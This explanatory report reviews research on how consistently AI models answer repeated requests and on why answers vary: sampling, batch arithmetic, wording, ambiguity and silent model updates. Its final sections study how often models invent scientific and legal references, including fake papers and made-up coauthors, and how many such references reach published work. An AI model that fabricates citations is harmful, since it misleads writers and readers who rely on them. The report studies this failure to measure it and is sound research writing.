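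### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used outcome consistency and 11 other measures to evaluate 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They tested the models on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answer keys and on GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning.

The protocol called for five runs of each task with the original wording, and the researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request. In separate tests, they made the models' software tools fail at random with 20% probability and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so most of the remaining variation in those models came from how the hardware does arithmetic.

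The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 corrects a mistake in an earlier draft's calculation of outcome consistency, so consistency scores from the draft are out of date.

Princeton reports corrected consistency scores on GAIA ranging from 0.58 to 0.84. A model that answered 79.2% of the questions correctly scored 0.84. Another that answered only 12.9% correctly got the same score because it failed most questions every time. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly but scored 0.60.

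For τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku give accuracy and outcome consistency. The other columns follow from those two numbers:

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Always solved | Mixed results | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2–3 tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7–8 tasks |
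| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16–18 tasks |

The stated protocol calls for five complete runs of the 26 tasks, but these scores cannot come from five runs and do match three. With three runs, GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78. A task with both successes and failures scores one ninth for consistency, and five such tasks among the 26 bring the average to 0.829.

Outcome consistency hardly differs between Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the table, and GPT-5.5, the newest, and the whole difference comes from two tasks. But GPT-5.5 would be far more useful to an airline, because it solves at least 18 tasks every time, while Claude 3 Haiku solves at most three. Outcome consistency doesn't reflect this because its formula treats a 20% success rate the same as an 80% one. A flat trend in outcome consistency can therefore accompany a large practical improvement,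 which pass^k would have shown.

The study's main conclusion is that accuracy has risen faster than reliability. Its overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with the severity of errors reported separately. On τ-bench, the score rises from 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, but on GAIA it has barely improved over time. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier than GAIA's open web does.

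The overall score has risen slowly partly because of how it is calculated. A third of it is robustness, which compares a model's accuracy under disturbance with its own normal accuracy, so a weak model can score well. Claude 3 Haiku already had a robustness of 0.98 on τ-bench, which left almost no room for improvement, and GPT-5.5 has 0.97.

The separate measures are more informative. Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its success rate, has clearly improved. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. On τ-bench, it was 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Consistency improved much less. Models tended to use the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

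Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more than tool failures did. On GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their normal accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions, while tool failures had little effect on most of them. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy from rewording and GPT-5.2 lost about 13% of its accuracy.

In the Princeton study, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suspect that larger models know more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Weak models may also look consistent because they fail the same hard tasks every time. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, found the opposite when they asked open models multiple-choice questions ten times each. Small models typically answered 50–85% of the questions consistently, and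 medium-sized models appeared to do much better. That study measured whether the answer stayed the same, so a model that gave different wrong answers did not count as consistent. "Small" may also mean different things in the two studies, since the smaller models in the Princeton study are commercial products such as GPT-4o mini.

The Princeton results cover only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each. The researchers also warn that testing at a temperature of zero may make models look more reliable than they are in normal use.

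### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

One objection to studies like this is that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a model that always gets the right answer is also perfectly consistent, and models will become reliable if they keep improving.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with 100% accuracy but point out that current models fall far short of that on realistic tasks. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its owner can find and fix or hand to a person, while the other may fail on different tasks every time.

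*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) has examples of this among recent models. Its researchers ran auditing tasks eight times on each of 11 models, including these six:

| Model | Average (pass^1) | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 22% | 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 18% | 16% |
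| Kimi K3 | 29% | 11% | 0% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average score, but GLM-5.2 solved 16% of the tasks in all eight runs (pass^8) and Kimi K3 solved 0%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are three points apart on average score and 13 points apart on pass^8. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, solved 87% of the tasks at least once and 44% every time, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 43% of the tasks.

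The objection is stronger for very easy tasks. If a model's average is 99.9% on ingredient lists, its pass^8 must be at least 99.2%, so the difference between the two measures hardly matters. But a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a failure to establish an average that high.

The researchers also discuss whether consistency is always desirable. A model that suggests the same ideas in every brainstorming session is consistent but not much help. They recommend weighting each measure to suit the application. For a form or an ingredient list, there is little reason to want variety.

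### Repeated runs on programming problems

Zhou and colleagues tested how much a single-run score overstates reliability on tasks with a definite right answer. They gave 16 models the 100 most recent free problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. For each problem, each model wrote five programs from detailed instructions, then five more from short ones. The temperature was 0.3 for models that allowed the setting. An automatic judge accepted or rejected each of the 16,000 programs.

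The researchers compared the share of successful runs with the share of problems that a model solved in all five runs, which is pass^5. They call the latter retry-free coverage. These are some of the results with the detailed instructions:

| Model | Successful runs | Solved in all five runs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 75.0% | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 47.5% | 12.1 |
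| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.4% | 50.0% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 36.0% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.8% | 43.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.4% | 32.0% | 2.4 |

The gap between a model's success rate and the share of problems it solved in every run comes from problems it solved in some runs but not others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, at 17.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same success rate, but the number of problems it solved in every run was seven higher. Qwen-Turbo's gap was small because it failed most of the problems in every run.

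Gaps tend to be largest for models in the middle of the range. This is expected mathematically, because a model has to succeed fairly often, but not always, to produce many mixed results. The gap for a particular model still has to be measured, since its size depends on how the failures are spread over the problems.

Zhou and colleagues highlight that GPT-4.1 succeeds in more runs than GPT-4.1-mini, but there are fewer problems that it solves every time. The difference in problems solved every time is only two or three, and the reversal disappears with the short instructions, where both models succeed in 59.2% of runs and GPT-4.1 solves 49% of the problems every time, against 47% for the smaller model. The reversal may well be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with 100 problems, their comparison of the two sets of instructions had less than a 20% chance of detecting a real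 change of four points.

Models that reason step by step before answering did not have smaller gaps than other models of similar accuracy. Only four of the 16 models reasoned this way, so the test could have missed a real advantage. All the results date from March and April 2026, and none of the models is now at the frontier.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Longer tasks, like longer lists, give a model more chances to make mistakes. Agents can notice and fix some of these mistakes, but in tests of long tasks they still succeed at least once much more often than they succeed consistently.

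*One Success Isn't Reliability* tests agents on business workflows in which their actions change stored records. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 runs, more than any other model, but solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs, a measure called pass^20. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.8% at least once and 22.0% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%. GPT-6 Astra was only fifth on average success, at 58.3%, so a buyer who compared only averages would have overlooked one of the two most dependable models.

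The pass^20 figures are probably a little high. The researchers used a plug-in estimate, which normally means raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs then adds 0.36 to the total, even though the model failed it once.

*Bank-World* is much smaller, with 25 tasks and eight runs of each, but it shows the same trade-off. In one setting, the Grok model solved 20 tasks at least once but only one in all eight runs. The Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six in all eight runs, while the Gemini model solved 19 at least once but no task in all eight runs. Each task is worth four percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

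The trade-off also appears in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), where experts wrote software engineering tasks for codebases that the agents had not seen. Over five runs of each task, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 47 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra completed 36. But GPT-6 Astra completed 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed nine. GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit scores also varied about half as much between runs of the same task. The researchers recommend Claude Opus 5.5 to users who can make several attempts and check them, and GPT-6 Astra to users who need the first attempt to be right.

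A model's total benchmark score can stay steady even when its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Fable 5.1 varied more between runs of the same task than any other model, yet its total score was the most stable, moving by about 0.4 points between runs of the benchmark, because its good and bad results on different tasks cancelled out. Testers therefore need to compare runs task by task to measure consistency, since the spread of total scores doesn't capture this variation.

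A model's consistency also varies with the type of task. GPT-6 Astra was among the steadiest models on business workflows and software engineering, but on the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* it was less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the same average. Claude Opus 5 did much better on engineering simulations than on business workflows. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), it had the best pass^3, 78.8%, on 17 tasks. That figure is not directly comparable with results that require 20 successes in a row, because three in a row is much easier.

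Repeated runs sometimes reveal failures that retrying is unlikely to fix. *DMAIC-Bench* tests whether agents make the right decisions in multi-stage data analysis. On one group of 18 tasks, 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three runs (a pass^3 of zero). One of them, GLM-5.3-Flash, failed every task all three times (a pass@3 of zero). On another group of 48 tasks, it solved 54% at least once and 31% every time, so retrying could help on those tasks.

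## Why the same request gives different answers

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not why. Different causes need different fixes. Clearer wording can fix an ambiguous request, for example, but a lower temperature can't, and neither will undo an update to the model. Testers can find the cause by removing possible sources of variation one at a time, starting with the easiest.

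### Chance in the choice of words

Most chatbots pick tokens at random, so some variation is deliberate. If the model accepts a temperature setting, the tester can set it to zero and repeat the runs. Any variation that disappears came from random token selection.

Removing randomness does not always make a model more reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They compared normal sampling with a temperature of zero on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop and web tasks. At zero, the share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for the OpenCUA model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. The researchers suggest that an agent without randomness adapts less well to small changes in its surroundings.

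Runs of the same task still differed at temperature zero. OpenCUA succeeded in 25.9% of runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three runs. The two figures would be equal if each task's three runs had the same outcome. The researchers had also removed the arithmetic effects described below, so the remaining differences probably came from the computer the agent was operating.

### Arithmetic at temperature zero

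Even for plain text requests, setting the temperature to zero often doesn't produce identical answers. Horace He explained the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025). It begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with the small numbers, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order can still change the total. In one demonstration, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The true total was zero, and the program produced 102 different results.

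The order of the additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each processor core can add up a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between them and then combine the parts. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, which the tester can neither see nor control. Other users' requests can therefore change how the software groups the additions, though their text does not leak into the answer.

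Thinking Machines Lab shows that the unpredictable order in which the chips' parallel cores finish is not the main cause of different answers, though many people blame it. A program that repeats the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one of these chips gets exactly the same result each time. A model's calculations also repeat exactly if the whole batch is the same.

Most rounding differences have no visible effect. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can determine which one scores higher. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so a single substitution can make two answers very different.

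The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. At 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. An ingredient list is much shorter, so such differences have less chance to build up.

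The remedy is to rewrite the parts of the software that add up numbers so that they add in the same order for every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 55 seconds with the new version, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software. Improving one component cut that to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the same approach.

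Only a model's operator can make this change, so tests of commercial models usually include some background variation. *How Repeated Runs Expose Instability Hidden by a Single Demo*, an overview of research on repeated testing, cites Anthropic's documentation, which warns that outputs can differ even at temperature zero.

### Wording, order and surrounding text

Requests that can mean the same thing, such as "List the ingredients" and "What goes into this pie?", give a model different sequences of tokens, so every score it computes can differ. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) analyses this by treating the model as a mathematical function and using a Taylor expansion, which estimates how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly.

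Bach's two extra sentences and the Princeton paraphrases both changed models' results. To find out which kinds of change do the most harm, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type:

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
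|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other damage to words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Symbols or blank lines at the start or end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Extra context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The table shows only the worst change in each group, so an ordinary typo lowers accuracy less than the first row suggests. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 2%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. The paraphrases may have been too easy, since GPT-4o wrote them and could have tidied up the questions. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly any steadier, since its average loss from the worst kinds of word damage fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

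Differences between versions of the same question accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' correctness. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so an unknown part of this could be chance. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests what models would deal with first in various situations, reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 checked paraphrases, each run four times. That result concerns overall rates, so individual answers could still have changed in opposite directions.

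Agents are also sensitive to their surroundings. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) reworded requests to agents and added distracting details and corrections, and success fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. That test had only 20 tasks and used models that are now old.

The order of the material can matter even if every word stays the same. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, asked 18 models each question six times with the material in different orders. They compared the content of the answers, so a model that chose the same option under a new letter did not count as changing its mind. This is the share of questions on which the answer changed at least once:

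| Reordered material | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 11% | 13% | 9% |
| Passages of evidence | 13% | 24% | 23% |
| Retrieved documents | 8% | 11% | 26% |
| Images | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Text and images together | 25% | 26% | 24% |

Some of these answers would have changed even if the order had stayed the same. To estimate how many, the researchers sent two Gemini models the same questions six times in the original order, at temperature zero. On one set of medical image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of questions when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it varied. Gemini 3 Flash changed its answer on 10% and 14%. Varying the order therefore seems to add about seven percentage points for Pro and four for Flash, so most of Flash's changes would have happened without it.

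Paruchuri and colleagues did not report this control for the Claude and GPT models. Those models' interfaces also rejected the temperature setting, so the figures for Claude and GPT include variation from random sampling. The table may therefore exaggerate how much more sensitive to order these models are than Gemini.

### Requests with more than one reading

When an apple pie recipe lists butter twice, a model may count the two entries separately in one run and together in the next. If the answer key accepts only one of these readings, the model will look unreliable.

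Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much of their agents' unreliability came from unclear instructions. They rewrote each OSWorld task to state what the marking program would check, without giving away the solution. In a separate test, they kept the original instructions and let agents retry up to five times after a failure. In one version of that test, a simulated user also explained what was wrong. These are the pass^3 results:

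| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries without explanation | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than several attempts with unclear ones. Kimi 2.5 gained little from clarification alone but a lot from an explanation after a failure. The simulated user had access to the test's own marking signals, so the results in the last row are probably better than most real users would achieve, because people do not always notice that an agent has failed or know why.

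Even with clarified instructions, GPT-5 succeeded in 68.1% of runs but solved only 57.6% of the tasks in all three runs. One reason for the gap is that an agent may choose a different plan each time, and some plans are more likely to fail. The researchers drew up a plan for each task from the agent's earlier successes and failures, then refined it once. With these plans, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose to 65.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell from 67.3% to 63.2% with the first plan, then rose to 66.2% with the refined one. The researchers suspect that their software gave Claude incomplete advice because Claude often worked by writing code, and the software missed some of what it had done.

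### One dataset and 480 analyses

Data analysis involves many small choices that the instructions rarely mention. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models to analyse government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to write code to combine 12 yearly files, identify people who had held the same post before, calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year, and test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. The researchers ran each model ten times on every combination of two prompt styles and four temperatures, for a total of 480 attempts.

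Most of the completed analyses found no statistically significant relationship, matching a human analyst's result, but a few found one. The estimates varied in size and could be positive or negative. Results differed between runs with identical settings, and even at temperature zero some estimates supported different conclusions.

The differences came mainly from how the programs prepared the data. Some left out files or read the years differently. Others handled missing department names differently, or sorted tied records in a different order, which changed which appointment counted as a person's first. The instructions, like those a manager might give a junior analyst, left these choices open. These open choices probably help explain why the answers varied at temperature zero. When two ways of handling the data are about equally likely, a rounding difference can switch the model from one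 to the other.

The study covers one dataset, and the models could not inspect and correct their results, though current agents usually can. Human analysts also disagree. Cui and Alexander cite an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

### Model updates and routing

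The same request can also produce a different answer because the system behind it has changed. Companies can retrain a model, edit the hidden instructions it receives with every request, or adjust a safety filter. They can also route requests, sending some to one model and some to another.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies disclose about changes to their models. All nine offer model names with a date or version number, but many users choose a general name that points to whichever version is current. Only two publish which version each general name stands for. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. None of the seven companies with a chatbot shows which exact version is answering, and none of the nine reports routing in its responses to software developers.

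A dated model name is safer than an undated one but doesn't guarantee that nothing has changed. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the question of whether a model still labelled "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" has the same configuration as it did a month earlier. Its developer may regard it as the same model even after adjusting the system around it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often services change by sending the single letter "x" to 189 of them every hour for more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and looked for shifts larger than the usual fluctuation. They found 37 likely changes on 29 services. The method is cheap and very sensitive, but it cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a shift in probabilities may be too small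 to affect any answer. It also works only on services that report probabilities, which only 23% of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that does not need these probabilities and tests it on 131 services.

If testers try one wording on Monday and another on Friday, any change caused by a model update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the wording. They can reduce this risk by alternating the conditions they are comparing.

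### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is scatter between attempts. For numerical answers, the average squared error is exactly the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a recipe calls for 200 grams of flour. Model F always reports 190 grams, so its bias is −10, its variance is zero and its mean squared error is 100. Model G reports 190 grams in half its runs and 210 in the other half. Its average is 200, so its bias is zero, but each answer is 10 grams from that average, so its variance and mean squared error are both 100. Averaging many answers would bring Model G's result close to 200 grams, while Model F's would stay at 190.

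In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) applied a similar split to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick a particular wrong option, and variance is a tendency to switch between options. They ran each question at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and calculated what share of the error was variance. That share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For a given question, it was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter ones, although accuracy was about the same.

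In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Each run of the multiple-choice tests used a different set of worked examples, so the measured variance includes the effect of surrounding text as well as chance.

Ingredient lists and forms are among the easier tasks. If the pattern holds for them, more of the remaining errors will be the same mistake in every run as models improve. Mehta's results also suggest this, since the steadiest model in that study made most of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently. Cui and Alexander found an extreme case when they split their analysis into five separate prompts. Gemini 3 Flash failed at the second step in every run because it mishandled the file paths, but it completed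 every run when it received the whole task in a single prompt.

### Finding the cause

A tester who sees different answers to the same request can check the possible causes in this order:

1. Choose a dated model version and repeat the exact request in new conversations. Ignore differences that don't matter, such as the order of the ingredients.
2. Set the temperature to zero, if the model allows it, and repeat. A fall in variation shows how much came from the random choice of words.
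3. Treat the remaining variation as background. Testers who run the model themselves can turn on software that keeps the order of additions fixed, after which identical requests should give identical text.
4. Change the wording or the order of the material, using the same number of runs as before. Count only the variation that exceeds the background.
5. Read the answers that differ. If more than one is defensible, clarify the request and test again.
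6. Repeat the original request on a later date. A shift well beyond the background suggests that the model or the system around it has changed.

Removing all this variation would make a model consistent but not necessarily correct. With the order of additions fixed, the Qwen model could have given the same wrong birthplace for Feynman all 1,000 times.

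## How often models invent references, in tests and in published work

A reference to a scientific paper is structured output that is easy to check, because libraries and publishers index almost everything in print. Some researchers ask models for references and look them up in those indexes. Others search millions of published papers for references to works that do not exist.

### Checking a reference

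Anyone who doubts a reference can check it in this order:

1. Does the work exist? Search for the title in indexes such as Google Scholar, Crossref or, for medicine, PubMed.
2. Does the identifier lead to it? Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that takes the reader to the publisher's page. Medical papers usually have a PubMed number as well.
3. Are the authors, journal and year right? Compare each with the index entry.
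4. Does the work support the claim? Read the relevant part next to the sentence that cites it.

A program can do the first three checks quickly, but the fourth usually requires someone who knows the subject. Most figures on invented references therefore leave out the fourth check, and several cover only the first.

Invented references tend to look right. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, examines one that a model produced in an experiment. The reference attributes a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology* to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider researches that subject and has published with the other two. The volume number fits the year, and the DOI starts like others from that journal but leads nowhere.

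Some references are harder to classify. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dentistry paper cited him for a work he did not recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint (a paper posted online without peer review) he had released in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. One checker might call this an invented work and another a real work cited incorrectly, so a test needs a rule for how closely titles must match.

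A search can also fail to find a reference that is real. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools through an automatic checker. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works, with faults such as a missing DOI or a title that had changed between versions.

### The test of 26 models

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it. The models had to give the title, authors, journal, year and an identifier, without searching the web. The 26 models came from eight developers and had release dates from March 2023 to May 2026. The researchers looked up every title in four indexes and reviewed each close match by hand. After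 they excluded empty and broken replies, 24,518 responses remained:

| Outcome | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| No such paper found | 55.4% |
| Real paper, with an identifier that leads to it | 30.9% |
| Real paper, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Model declined to answer | 1.7% |

More than half of the responses therefore failed the first check. Another 12% failed the second, sometimes because the identifier belonged to an unrelated paper. For example, one model gave the exact title of a study on fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

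The 55.4% figure depends heavily on which models the researchers included, and some of them are very small. Ministral 3B invented 98.4% of its references, and none of the rest had a working identifier. Claude Opus 4.8, at the low end, invented 10.2%. The models first released in 2026 invented 35.3%, which is a better guide to recent performance, though it covers only five models.

A model's size mattered more than whether it was open or commercial. When the test included models of several sizes from one developer, the smallest gave the fewest real papers with working identifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave them in 13.1% of responses, compared with 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, invented references less often than 10 of the 15 commercial models, while OpenAI's two open models invented 78.6% and 89.2% of their references.

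### Real papers with invented coauthors

When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and invented the rest. It could have avoided the mistake by writing "et al." after the first author, which the marking rules accepted.

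Three of the better models show how much this matters to the final score:

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among those | Right in every field, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would score about the same if the test stopped after the second check. With the third check included, Opus 4.6 is right more than twice as often. Its 54.6% was the highest score among the 26 models, 11 of which got every field right less than a tenth of the time.

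Wrong coauthors do less harm than an invented paper, because a reader can still find the work from its title. They are also easy to fix, since a writer who finds the paper in an index can copy the full record. But a writer who recognizes the title and first author may assume the rest is correct and not check it.

### A low rate achieved by declining

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable bibliographic details. For every 100 requests, it named a real paper about 38 times and invented a reference about 10 times, so 21.3% of the references it supplied were invented.

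Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented 13.0% of its references and almost never declined to give one. Per 100 requests, Claude Opus 4.8 therefore invented only about three fewer references than Sonnet, and it gave far fewer real papers. The models did not all receive the same number of requests for each passage, so a difference of three is too small to mean much.

A refusal is still more useful to a writer than a convincing fake. But comparing models on invented references requires both the share of requests each model answers and the share of those answers that are wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model to decline often enough for this to matter, at 14.9% of requests.

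### How the task changes the rate

Topaz and colleagues set a difficult task. The model had to find a paper to fill a specific gap in a passage, but for 50 of the 69 passages the reference originally printed there was itself invented, so some of those passages may have no real paper that fits. Asking for every bibliographic field may also encourage models to fill them all. But the marking was lenient in that any real paper counted, even one unrelated to the passage.

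The researchers used the 50 passages to test whether the same text would lead a model to invent the same reference, and it rarely did. On average, the models' titles had little in common with the fake ones in published work, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Models mostly make up new references instead of repeating known ones, so a list of known fakes would catch very few future ones.

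Models invent fewer references when they can choose what to cite. In an experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health disorders and invented nearly 20% of the 176 references. Of the rest, 45% contained errors, often in the DOI.

The rate was lower still in a legal test by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* They gave about 100 drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations to court cases. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its citations, a significantly higher rate than the earlier GPT-4o models. The newer models also cited more cases, and less famous ones. That might explain part of the increase, since well-known cases appear far more often in training data, but the researchers did not show this.

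None of these tests gives a rate for chatbots that search the web before answering. The newest model in the biomedical test dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover models released in the second half of that year.

### An audit of 111 million references

To find out how many invented references reach readers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free collection of biomedical journal articles.

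The researchers' program searched for each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works and repaired titles that the software had misread. After that, 1.54% of the references still had no match. The researchers looked these up in Google Scholar and labeled the ones they could not find there "unmatched".

Many unmatched references are real, because formatting can cause the software to miss a match and no index covers every journal. These failures occurred at a fairly steady rate before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The researchers therefore treat that earlier rate as the normal error of their method and count only the increase since then as invented references. For example, if 10 in every 1,000 references had no match in 2021 and 13 in every 1,000 had no match in 2025, they would estimate three invented references per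 1,000, although nobody could tell which three of the 13 were invented.

By August 2025, the last month in the data, the increase had reached these levels:

| Collection | Main subjects | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
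| PubMed Central | Medicine, after peer review | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued from September to December, this comes to 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total was in PubMed Central.

The method's weakness is that it would also count references as invented if something else had made their titles harder to match after 2022. But there is good evidence that language models are the main cause. On arXiv, subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44, and so did individual papers with more of these signs. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after people had started using chatbots to write. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this rise came from newer tools that find and insert citations automatically.

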